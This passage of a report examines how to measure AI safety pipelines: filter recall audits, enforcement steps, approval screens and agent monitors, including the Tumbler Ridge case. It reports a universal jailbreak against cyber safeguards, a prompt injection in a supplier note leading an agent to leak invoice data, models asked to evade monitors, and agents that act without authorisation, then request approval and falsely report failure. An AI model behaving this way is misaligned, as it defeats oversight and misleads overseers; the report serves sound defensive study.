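### GPT-5.6 with blocking off and on

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports a similar comparison on a much larger product. OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without redesign. It then applied the best one it found and measured the model's success on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

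| Pipeline | Success of the attack |
| --- | --- |
| Blocking off | 83.0% |
| Blocking on | 10.0% |
| Blocking on, after further fixes | 0% |

The model scored 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its skill. Turning on blocking removed about 88% of the successes. Nobody could have predicted this from the monitor's 80.6% recall on a separate cybersecurity test set, because these tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls, which give the safeguards many chances to intervene.

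The 0% applies to one attack on a pipeline that OpenAI had improved in response to that attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, found general ways past the safeguards in the cyber domain in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers knew things about the safeguards that real attackers would not. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses they reported, but the institute expects more testing to reveal similar ones.

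A whole-system score depends on who attacks and how hard they try. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from another, even though the second used about a thirtieth of the search effort.

### The costs of testing everything together

Rare failures take many trials to find. Chen and colleagues calculate that if none of 40 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 8.8%. Their main comparison took 18,480 runs but covered only a small part of the 19,045 possible ordered stacks of up to four defences.

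It is also hard to tell from the final result where a failure occurred. To find out why their four-defence stack failed 38 harmless tasks, three of the researchers compared records of each task with runs using single defences and smaller stacks.

Each change to the system calls for a new test. With the same four-defence stack and the same harmless tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5% of the tasks, Qwen-Max 47.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 50%. AI companies often replace models and adjust filters, so a whole-system score can go out of date quickly.

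### Logging every stage on the same cases

Defenders of stage measurement can reply that testing the assembled system can produce detection recall, enforcement reliability and the end-to-end prevention rate from the same cases. Testers run each case through the system and log what every stage received, whether it raised a flag, what it decided, when any block took effect and whether the harm had already happened.

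The log should also cover safeguards that didn't run because an earlier one had already stopped the action. Sohail and Haider recorded only the first layer to stop each action, so their log for the full system couldn't show that the software's own permission check would have stopped the forbidden actions too. Testers can get this information by sending every case to every detector and recording each verdict without acting on it. If one safeguard changes the text that another receives, they still need some runs with safeguards switched on and off.

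Logging the input and output of each defence makes failures much easier to repair. Chen and colleagues did this and found that their four-defence stack was losing information about where content came from. Preserving that information raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 5% to 35%, while attack success on the standard tests stayed at zero.

With a shared log, the multiplication also becomes exact. In the example of 1,000 harmful requests, the model lets through 80 (8%), and the filter misses 43 of those 80 (53.75%). Multiplying the two rates gives 4.3%, the leak rate that a test of the whole system would measure.

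## Whether measured detection recall holds in use

A company can measure a filter's precision by having reviewers check its alerts for false alarms. To measure recall, it also has to search the messages that the filter let through, because a missed violation raises no alert and looks like the harmless traffic around it.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that checking alerts alone cannot show how many violations a filter missed. They study any first-pass filter that selects items for later review, such as a search for relevant documents in a lawsuit. Two sets of traffic could contain the same flagged messages, while every unflagged message is harmless in one set and a violation in the other. Reviewers who open only the flagged messages would see identical evidence from both sets, so they could not tell which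 one they have.

### Perfect recall on paper

Suppose a company's filter flags 2,000 of 100,000 messages. Reviewers check all 2,000 and confirm 900 violations. The filter flagged every violation the company knows of, so recall appears to be 100%.

The reviewers then pick 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged messages at random and find 6 violations. If 0.6% of the whole unflagged pile is in violation, the filter missed about 588, and its recall is 900 / (900 + 588), or 60%. (Six is a small number to build on, and sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 41% to 81%.)

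Even if the reviewers had found no violations in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages, they could not have concluded that recall was 100%. They could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of unflagged messages were violations, which would still allow 293 misses and a recall of 75%.

Reviewers have to read far more messages when violations are rare. The filter in the first section missed 5 harmful messages among the 989,906 it didn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read about 198,000 of them to expect to find one. To show that recall was at least 90%, reviewers would have to read about 236,000 and find no violations. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, without assumptions about where the misses lie, any method of choosing messages needs a number of labels of this order. The labels needed increase with the number of unflagged messages divided by the number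 of misses the audit has to rule out.

Recall can also be low when missed violations are a small share of all traffic. Suppose an audit correctly establishes that missed violations make up at most 0.5% of traffic. If violations are 1% of traffic, recall could be as low as 50%.

### Other ways of finding misses

Cheaper methods exist, but each can push the estimate in its own direction. In the same service, suppose that 1,000 of the unflagged messages look suspicious because they scored just below the filter's cutoff, and that 200 of these are violations. The other 97,000 contain 388. Depending on how the company audits, it could report any of these figures for one unchanged filter:

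| What the reviewers check | Misses they estimate | Recall they report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged messages only | 0 | 100% |
| 500 suspicious unflagged messages | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 random unflagged messages | 588 | 60% |
| 500 suspicious and 500 ordinary unflagged messages, pooled | 9,996 | 8% |
| The same 1,000, corrected for how they were chosen | 588 | 60% |
| 1,000 random unflagged messages, with an error-prone reviewer | 1,016 | 47% |

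Auditing only suspicious messages overstates recall because it ignores the misses that looked innocent. Pooling suspicious and ordinary messages understates recall if the sample contains a larger share of suspicious messages than the full set. Suppose the reviewers find 100 violations among 500 suspicious messages and 2 among 500 ordinary ones. If they treat the combined rate of 10.2% as typical of all unflagged messages, they estimate nearly 10,000 misses. Scaling up each group separately gives 200 misses among the suspicious messages and 388 among the ordinary ones, for a total of 588.

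Pinterest, the image-sharing site, runs a more refined version every day, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). A post's chance of entering the audit rises with its views and with a risk score from the site's safety models. The audit then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias towards risky content. A small constant in the formula keeps every post's chance above zero. Without it, the audit could skip posts that the score rates as safe, and a filter built on the same score would miss them too.

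The estimate can be imprecise even when the weighting is correct. In the example above, two messages account for 388 of the 588 estimated misses. If the reviewers had found one ordinary violation instead of two, they would have reported a recall of 70%.

Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that go to violating posts. The same sampling would also work for measuring the filter's recall, which they don't do. The result would depend on whether the audit counts posts or views. A filter that catches 99 violating posts that nobody saw and misses one with a million views has a recall of 99% by posts and almost 0% by views.

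#### Who checks the sample

Pinterest has a language model label the sampled posts, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The model makes mistakes, and when violations are rare, the most harmful ones are false positives. Dobi and colleagues give the example of content in which 0.1% of items break the rules. A reviewer that wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless items will then produce about as many false findings as real ones.

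In the last row of the table, the reviewer catches 90% of real violations but wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless messages. It therefore labels 1.04% of the random sample as violations, when the true share is 0.6%. Where r is the reviewer's own recall and f its false positive rate, the correction is:

True share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

This brings the estimate back to 0.6%, provided somebody has measured r and f on a similar sample. Pinterest measures them by comparing the model's labels with those of human specialists.

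A company can also run a stronger reviewer offline, such as a slower model that rereads old traffic with more context than the live filter had. This covers far more messages than people can, but the reviewer finds only the violations it can recognise. If it shares training data or a misreading of the policy with the filter, both will miss the same violations and the filter's recall will look too high. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The reviewer can also wrongly flag harmless messages that the filter passed, which makes recall look too low.

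Seeded tests avoid the search altogether and are the only practical option for some very rare harms, but testers can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of.

User reports are inexpensive but miss many violations. Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report content they went looking for, and that rare categories produce too few reports to track. On Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Underreporting is probably worse for a chatbot, because the person who receives forbidden instructions is usually the one who asked for them.

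### A ceiling from user reports

Reports are too selective to provide an estimate of recall, but they can set an upper bound on it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) derives this bound for online platforms that remove posts automatically and also receive reports about posts they left up. The paper is theoretical and contains no platform data.

If T is the number of correct removals and M the number of missed violations, then:

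Recall = T / (T + M)

Nobody knows M. But the platform does know C, the number of posts it left up and later removed because a report showed that they had broken the rules all along. Each of these was a miss, so M is at least C. A larger M makes the fraction smaller, and therefore:

Recall ≤ T / (T + C)

The ceiling is valid no matter who reports or how often. If hardly anyone reports, C is small and the ceiling is too high to be informative. Later reports can only lower it.

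Agarwal and colleagues imagine a platform with 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall was at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. If the platform had set a target of 95%, it could tell from its own records, without an audit, that it had missed the target. When nearly all removals are correct, recall is below 95% if confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of removals.

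The main condition is that T must include every correct removal of the relevant content, whichever system made it. Platforms often have several such systems, such as automatic classifiers, occasional sweeps, and account bans that also remove the account's posts. Suppose the 1,000,000 removals came from one classifier, and other systems removed another 1,660,000 violating posts. The ceiling is then 2,660,000 / 2,800,000, or 95%, and the contradiction disappears. Agarwal and colleagues consider this the weakest point of the method, because leaving out a system makes the ceiling too low and produces false accusations.

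The count of misses can also be wrong. A post that the platform removed because its rules changed or new evidence arrived was not a miss at the time, and ten reports about one post count as one miss. If a share δ of the confirmed reports are not genuine misses, C falls to (1 − δ)C. In the example, a 95% recall is possible only if more than 62% of the confirmed reports are not genuine misses. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing such break-even values so that readers can judge whether an error that large is plausible.

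A subtler mistake is to estimate T from a sample. Suppose a platform makes 100 removals, all correct, and misses 5 posts, so its true recall is 95.2%. If an audit wrongly puts precision at 95%, the estimate of T is 95 and the calculated ceiling is 95 / 100, or 95%, which is below the true recall. Using the total number of removals for T avoids this error but gives a slightly looser ceiling.

A low ceiling shows that recall is poor, but recall can still be poor when the ceiling is high. A platform that confirms no reports has a ceiling of 100%. The platform decides which reports to confirm, so it can raise its ceiling by rejecting more of them.

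For an AI service, T would be the number of correct blocks and C the number of confirmed reports of harmful answers that got through. The resulting limit applies to detection and enforcement combined, because C would also include messages that the filter flagged but the system failed to block. To get a limit on detection recall alone, a company would have to count correct flags in T and exclude from C any report about a message that the filter had flagged.

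### From saved answers to a running system

Even an unbiased audit measures a detector only under the conditions of that audit. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) measured one detector both on saved text and inside a running system in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. They gave four language models 528 prompts about chemicals and materials. A program extracted checkable claims, such as molecular formulas, from each answer and compared them with scientific databases. When a claim failed the check, the program gave the model the correct value and had it answer again.

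| Type of error | Recall on saved answers | Recall in the running loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong molecular formula | 92% | 82% |
| Wrong formation energy | 31% | 19% |

In the offline test, the program read a fixed set of answers. In the loop, the model wrote a new answer, and the program could catch an error only if the model restated the claim in a form the program could read. Timing and the surrounding text also affected what the program detected.

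Part of the drop may come from how Polat and colleagues calculated recall. Their denominator was the questions that a model got wrong in the original run. If the model answered correctly the second time, there was no error to flag, but the case could still count against recall.

The difference between the offline recall of 92% and the recall of 82% in the loop affects forecasts of the error rate after correction. The models got 22% of their stated formulas wrong at first, and when the program flagged a wrong formula, the correction worked 97% of the time. With the recall from the loop, the expected error rate after correction is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%. The observed rate was about 4%. The forecast using the offline recall would have been 2.4%.

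Polat and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which wrote its formulas with special subscript characters. The detector couldn't read them, so its recall in the loop was close to zero even though half of the formulas were wrong. A safety filter could fail in the same way if a routine model update changed how answers are formatted.

Polat and colleagues then added a second detector, which ran the same question through the model several times and flagged the answer if the results disagreed. This raised recall for formation energy in the loop from 19% to about 94%, counting only values that the program could extract, but the error rate of the answers stayed flat or rose slightly.

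One reason is that the new detector flagged almost everything. For Claude Sonnet 5, it flagged 94% of formation-energy answers, including 94% of the correct ones. Flagging 94% of answers at random would give the same recall. The other reason is that the detector didn't supply the correct value, so the model often replaced one wrong number with another. Only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the retry.

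These are factual errors by cooperative models, so the drop may not be the same size for harmful requests. But the study shows that recall measured on saved text can overstate recall in use when the live system changes what the detector reads.

### What the monitor can see

Some violations don't show in the text that a monitor reads. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an AI office assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new colleague. One file in the folder has a harmless name but contains pay guidance restricted to managers and the personnel department. Nothing in the request or the file list reveals the restriction.

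Wu and Gong wrote 120 such cases, half with a violation and half without, and ran five models on each. They reviewed all 600 records by hand and found 304 actual violations. A simple filter that searched the visible text for signs such as salary figures caught 40% of these violations. Its precision was 96%, so a company that checked only the alerts would have thought the filter worked very well.

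They also built a monitor called Sentinel, which has a map of the organisation showing who works there, which contacts are external and who may read each document. Before an action takes place, Sentinel can compute how it would change the organisation and check whether the result would break a rule. Its recall can't exceed the share of violations for which the map holds all the necessary facts.

In a separate experiment, Wu and Gong removed facts from the map and measured what remained of Sentinel's recall:

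| Facts available | Recall |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 100% |
| No labels for who may read each document | 90% |
| Random half of the people and documents | 52% on average |
| No scope labels (internal, external and so on) | 40% |
| No people or documents | 20% |

Removing the most connected external contact lowered recall by 23 points, even though the rules stayed the same. Better rules could not have recovered the cases whose facts were missing.

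The 100% at the top is an ideal starting point assumed for the experiment. Against the hand-reviewed records, Sentinel missed 37 of the 304 violations even with the full map, a recall of 88%. Thirteen of those misses came from cases that Wu and Gong had designed to be safe, but in which a model did something harmful they hadn't anticipated. These 13 would not have counted as violations if they had scored Sentinel by each case's intended label.

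A filter that reads one message at a time can't catch a plan that a user spreads over ten conversations. A test set of single messages won't reveal this, because every violation in it is visible in one message.

A monitored model can also change what its monitor sees. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports lower monitor recall in some tests where OpenAI asked the model to evade monitoring. The errors in the chemistry and office studies were accidental, so their recall figures don't cover deliberate evasion.

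### Cutoffs and the mix of cases

Most detectors give each message a score, and the company chooses the cutoff above which a message counts as flagged. Recall depends heavily on that choice. A detector tested on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages might perform like this:

| Cutoff | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
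| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 200 | 85% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 2,000 | 98% | 20% |

A company could advertise a recall of 98% and run the product at a cutoff of 0.9, because users would not tolerate one false alarm in every five harmless messages. Recall is meaningful only at the cutoff in use and next to its false positive rate. (Flagging everything gives a recall of 100%.)

The company also has to fix the cutoff before it looks at the test results. If it tries many cutoffs and reports the one that scored best on the test cases, some of that score is luck. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend this rule to any case where a team uses the audit to improve the filter. A team that finds six misses and retrains on them needs a fresh audit, because the new filter was trained on cases from the old one.

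Responses other than "allow" and "block" raise a similar problem. Sentinel can also ask the user to clarify, and Wu and Gong counted this as a miss when the action was a violation, since the user might say yes. Ten of the 37 misses were clarification requests. Counting them as detections would raise recall from 88% to 91% without any change to the monitor.

The mix of easy and hard cases can move recall even more. The filter in the earlier example flagged 95% of plain harmful requests and 30% of disguised ones. When 10% of harmful requests are disguised, its overall recall is 88.5%. If users learn to disguise their requests and the disguised share rises to half, recall falls to 62.5%, even though the filter still flags the same share of each kind. For the same reason, nobody can rank ChatGPT agent's two monitors by their recall on separate test sets.

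Reporting recall for each kind of case solves much of this, because recall within a group depends only on the true matches in that group. The F1 score is less suitable because it combines precision and recall, so it also depends on the share of true matches in the group. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a study of software that works out which companies belong together, gives an example. A program that answered "yes" to every pair would have an F1 score of 98.6 out of 100 on one group of cases, where 97% of the pairs were true matches, and 18.5 on another, where only 10% were.

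Even within one group, the cases a detector misses may differ from those it catches. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labelled job adverts as remote or not. The model's recall was about 95% when judged by the text of the advert. It was lower when judged by what the employer had entered in a separate field, though still above 80% in eight of ten groups. The remote jobs that the model missed also paid about 8% more than those it caught in the same group. If a safety filter with 95% recall showed a similar pattern, the 5% of violations it missed could be the most skilful and cause most of the harm.

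### What a recall figure has to come with

Agarwal and colleagues list the details that an outsider would need to check a platform's figures. Adapted to an AI filter, and with the problems above in mind, a report on recall should state:

- what counts as a violation, who labelled the cases and what information they had
- how many violations reviewers found among flagged and unflagged cases, and how they chose the unflagged ones
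- the cutoff, when the company fixed it and the false positive rate at that cutoff
- the recall for each kind of violation and the share of each kind in the test
- what the detector could see, and whether it ran on saved text or in the working product
- whether anyone was trying to evade it
- the dates of the test and the versions of the model, filter and policy

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content" and explain how they calculated them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules don't define accuracy or require a target in advance. The wording is also a problem for recall, because a sample of removed content can show how many removals were correct but not how many violations stayed online. To calculate recall, a platform also has to check content it left up.

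## Whether a detected violation is actually stopped

After a detector flags a violation, stopping it depends on five more conditions. The alert has to reach the person or system that decides on a response, and the decision has to be correct. The action has to come before the harm is irreversible, it has to have the intended effect, and the effect has to last. Enforcement reliability is the product of the success rates for these five conditions, if testers measure each rate only on the cases that met all the earlier conditions.

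Suppose a detector correctly flags 1,000 violations:

| Step | Success rate at this step | Violations still on course to be stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The alert arrives | 98% | 980 |
| The decision is correct | 90% | 882 |
| The action comes in time | 85% | 750 |
| The action has the intended effect | 95% | 712 |
| The effect lasts | 90% | 641 |

Every step scores at least 85%, but overall enforcement reliability is only 64%. The last step also needs to be measured over a set period, because a test that ends right after a block can't show whether the user or agent tried again an hour later.

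Enforcement reliability is different from uptime, the share of time that a system is running. A filter that runs without interruption but writes every alert to a file that nobody opens has an uptime of 100% and an enforcement reliability of zero. Uptime mostly limits the first step, where its effect depends on what the pipeline does during an outage. Letting everything through allows every violation in that period to succeed, while blocking everything prevents the violations but also stops all legitimate work.

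### From the alert to the reviewer

An alert can fail to pass from one program to the next. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, built a pipeline in which a language model, GLM-5.2, made a decision about a case, audited the decision and then handled any escalation. The 60 cases came from complaints to a US consumer finance regulator. Rahman damaged the evidence for each case in three ways: compressing it, leaving parts out and adding conflicting information.

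The audit step detected the damage in all 141 cases where the software could read its output. In another 38 cases, the output was not in the required format, so the next program would have received no usable alert. Counting those, 79% of the audits produced a usable alert.

A human review queue can let through far more violations. The filter in the first section raised 10,094 alerts per million messages, of which 95 were real. If reviewers have time for 5,000 alerts and pick them at random, they see about half of the real ones. Enforcement reliability then can't exceed 50%, even if the reviewers never make a mistake and every block is instant. Combined with the filter's 95% recall, this means the pipeline prevents at most 47% of violations.

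Making the filter more sensitive can make this worse. Here is the same service with 100 harmful messages per million and four possible detection thresholds:

| Detection recall | False positive rate | Alerts | Share reviewed | Most violations prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.3% | 3,080 | 100% | 80 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5,090 | 98% | 88 |
| 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 50% | 47 |
| 98% | 3% | 30,095 | 17% | 16 |

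Lowering the detection threshold to raise recall from 90% to 95% almost halves the number of violations stopped, because the extra false alerts crowd out the real ones.

Most of the drop in prevention comes from reviewing alerts in random order. If reviewers opened the highest-scoring alerts first, they would read roughly the same 5,000 messages at the lower threshold as at the stricter one, and prevention would stay near 88%. Reviewing alerts in order of arrival is worse than picking at random. If a million messages arrive every day, the backlog grows by 5,094 alerts a day, and after a month a new alert waits about a month for review, which is too late to prevent any harm that happens sooner.

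The company could instead block every flagged message until a reviewer clears it. That would prevent up to 95% of violations, but about 5,000 harmless messages in every million would stay blocked without review.

### Whether the decision is correct

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before taking consequential actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how often people approve requests they should refuse. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

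Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Hossain and colleagues divided them among four versions of the approval screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
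| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the evidence that rearranging it helps is weaker. After adjustment, the consequence screen lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, a recall of 89.2%. If every flagged action went to a reviewer and the approval rates in the table still applied, reviewers with the short description would prevent about 40% of all violations, and reviewers with the consequence screen about 68%. Reviewers on the job could easily do worse, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, while someone who sees 500 harmless requests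 in a row gets used to clicking "approve".

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues ran two small open models on 120 tasks containing an attack and 120 harmless ones, with this automatic gate off and on:

| Agent | Gate | Unsafe actions carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
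| Qwen3 8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate removed about 88% of the unsafe actions for each agent. Comparing this figure with the monitor's recall of 89.2% doesn't show how reliable enforcement was, because the two come from different test cases and the gate also blocks any action that the monitor lacks the information to judge. On the cases used to measure recall, the gate would have blocked 113 of 120, or 94%.

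Blocking uncertain cases helped when the monitor had less information. When Hossain and colleagues hid part of the event record from the monitor, its recall on violations spread over several steps fell from 86% to 64%. Llama carried out only 8 unsafe actions, up from 6, because the gate blocked most of the cases it could no longer classify. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83% to 77%.

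### Whether the action comes in time

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) scored how early a detector flags that a coding agent has started to do something it shouldn't, such as stealing data or giving itself extra permissions. They had language models write thousands of agent runs based on 127 patterns of real incidents, and marked the first harmful step in each bad run. The main test used 108 bad runs and 108 matching clean ones. Each detector received one step at a time, before the agent carried it out.

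Their main measure is the early intervention rate. It is the share of detected bad runs in which the first alert comes at the first harmful step or within the next three. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all bad runs that the detector caught early, shown in the last column:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Early intervention rate | Caught early, of all bad runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
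| 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 20% |
| 23 categories of forbidden behaviour | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 2% |
| A language model, GPT-4.1 mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 85% |
| The rules, with unclear steps passed to the model | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 30% |

The text-matching rules have a respectable recall, but their timing was no better than flagging a step at random, which would score 24%. Most of their alerts were too early. On average, the first alert came five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because the rules matched suspicious patterns in harmless code.

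If such an alert shuts the agent down for good, the violation never takes place, but the rules would also shut down 78% of the clean runs. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong and lets the agent continue, the violation goes ahead unless another alert follows. The test records only the first alert, so it can't show whether another would have followed.

The early intervention rate can also overstate how often an alert comes in time. An alert three steps after the first harmful step counts as early, but an agent can delete a database in a single step. This matters less for the language model, whose median delay was zero steps. Its early intervention rate was 100% for destructive actions, 78% for data theft and 72% for gaining extra permissions, with about 18 runs in each category. Nobody stopped an agent in this test. The scores measure when the alert came, so any delay between the alert and the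 shutdown would be additional.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found in *The Agent Knew* that AI agents sometimes take an unauthorised action and then ask for permission as though they had not yet taken it. When the approver refuses, the agent reports that it could not complete the task. Among 1,081 violations in which the agent had already seen that the action was forbidden, its final report was false 70% of the time after such a late request and 8% of the time otherwise.

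Anyone who measured enforcement from the approval records would count that refusal as a success. To find out what happened, testers have to check the state of the system, for example whether the file still exists.

### Whether the action works and the effect lasts

Fayyazi and colleagues also tested how long an intervention lasts. They gave four open models two versions of each task, which differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy. That fact determined whether the agent was allowed to take a critical action. This let them count both the violations the intervention prevented and the legitimate work it blocked.

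The detector reads the model's internal activations just before each action and estimates whether the action is unauthorised. If it flags the action, the system adjusts the activations, a technique called steering, and has the model write that turn again. The researchers restarted each task just before an earlier violation and compared runs with and without the intervention.

On Google's Gemma-4, steering a single flagged turn cut violations on that turn from 41% to 5.5%, a reduction of 87%. But when the agents continued for six more turns, 70% of the prevented violations happened after all. The agents still had the same goal and the same conversation, so they tried again.

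Checking every action worked much better for three of the four models. The last column adds an approver who decides on every flag after the first:

| Model | Prevented violations that came back after one steered turn | Violations when every action is checked | Violations with an approver as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4 | 70% | 68% → 15% | 70% → 9% |
| Qwen3.8 | 59% to 65% | 41% → 5% | 41% → 7% |
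| Muse Glimmer | 59% to 65% | 38% → 17% | 35% → 20% |
| gpt-oss | 16% | 77% → 63% | 78% → 60% |

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss is the exception. Few of its prevented violations recurred, but few were prevented in the first place. The likely reason is that steering often failed to change what gpt-oss did. Poor detection is a less likely explanation, since the detector flagged 84% to 98% of violations just before the action. The approver helped little because the turn rewritten after the first flag runs without another check, so any violation that remains after steering is carried out.

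Checking every action reduced the share of authorised tasks that Gemma-4 completed from 100% to 94%. Adding the approver brought it back to 100%. However, the approver in these runs was a program that applied the correct permission rule, so it made none of the mistakes that the volunteers made in the approval experiment.

Checking every action also makes speed more important. A second language model that read the agent's reasoning prevented about as many violations on the flagged turn as the activation detector, but it took 33 seconds per check, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the detector. Over 20 actions, the language model would add 11 minutes.

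#### Getting the agent to repair the damage

A pipeline can correct some violations after they occur. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do scientific research on their own and break research rules, for instance by tuning a method on the test data or inventing a citation. A monitor reviews the agent's work as it proceeds and sends it corrections. When the agent tries to finish, the system keeps the session open so that the monitor can review the remaining steps and send further corrections, up to a time limit.

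Siow and colleagues ran each of 20 tasks with three agents, once with the monitor and once without, for 60 pairs of runs. The average number of violations left at the end was 14.9 without the monitor and 9.4 with it, a 36.8% reduction.

In 8 of the 60 pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the unmonitored one. The researchers traced all 67 violations that remained in those eight runs:

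| What went wrong | Violations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The live monitor never detected it | 57 | 85.1% |
| The feedback came too late | 7 | 10.4% |
| The agent's repair was incomplete | 3 | 4.5% |

In these runs, better detection would have helped far more than better enforcement. Agents rarely ignored the feedback. When a repair was incomplete, the agent had usually fixed one instance of the problem and left the others, or had later repeated the mistake.

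Enforcement reliability can't be calculated from the table, because it shows that 10 detected violations survived but not how many the agents repaired. The table also covers only the runs with the worst results. The auditor that counted the violations at the end partly used the same language model as the live monitor, so both may have missed the same ones.

Rahman's pipeline is the opposite case. Detection was strong, but the escalation step recovered in none of its 112 readable outputs. It may have had no way to recover, since a model that detects that a document is missing can't restore it without access to the original.

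The result comes from one run of one model, and Rahman scored it from the model's own account of its success, without an independent check. The experiment also didn't measure whether escalation ended in a safe refusal to decide, which would often count as successful enforcement in a safety pipeline.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. The company's fullest public account of its decisions is a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

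In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Staff had considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*.

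The shooter also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

| Step | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Automated detection on the first account | Worked |
| Human review against OpenAI's usage rules | Found a violation |
| Ban on the first account | Took effect in June 2025 |
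| Decision on telling the police | No referral under the threshold at the time |
| Keeping the banned user off ChatGPT | Failed |
| Detection on the second account | Not publicly known |

OpenAI detected and banned the first account, but the ban did not keep the user away from ChatGPT. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which reported that ChatGPT had advised the user, on a second account, how to avoid being flagged again. If that is accurate, ChatGPT helped to undermine OpenAI's detection. The magazine's reporter said that OpenAI had declined to answer questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

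The decision not to contact the police is harder to score, because OpenAI has changed its criteria. The company worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement on a more flexible standard. Someone can now be considered an imminent risk even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if the company discovered it today.

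The same decision can therefore be correct under the rules of June 2025 and an error under the later ones. A company that scores its reviewers only against its own written threshold will miss cases where the threshold itself is the problem. Some people at OpenAI may have thought the threshold was a problem at the time. Vennavally-Rao cites a Wall Street Journal report that some safety staff wanted to alert the police.

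The public record does not show whether a referral would have prevented the deaths. CP24 reported that authorities had already had contact with the shooter several times, including apprehensions under British Columbia's Mental Health Act. The provincial government is suing OpenAI and alleges that one phone call to the police could have prevented the tragedy (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

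More evidence may emerge from documents that British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce. The company is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (October 2026).

One case also can't show how often reviewers make the wrong decision. That would require a sample of the accounts they reviewed but didn't refer, with some information about what happened afterwards.

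### Wrongful enforcement

A pipeline can raise its enforcement reliability by acting on every flag, but it will then act against many people who did nothing wrong. The wrongful enforcement rate is the share of harmless cases in which the pipeline takes action. It can be much lower than the detector's false positive rate if reviewers catch most false alerts. In the first section's example, the second check cut the share from 1% to about 0.01%.

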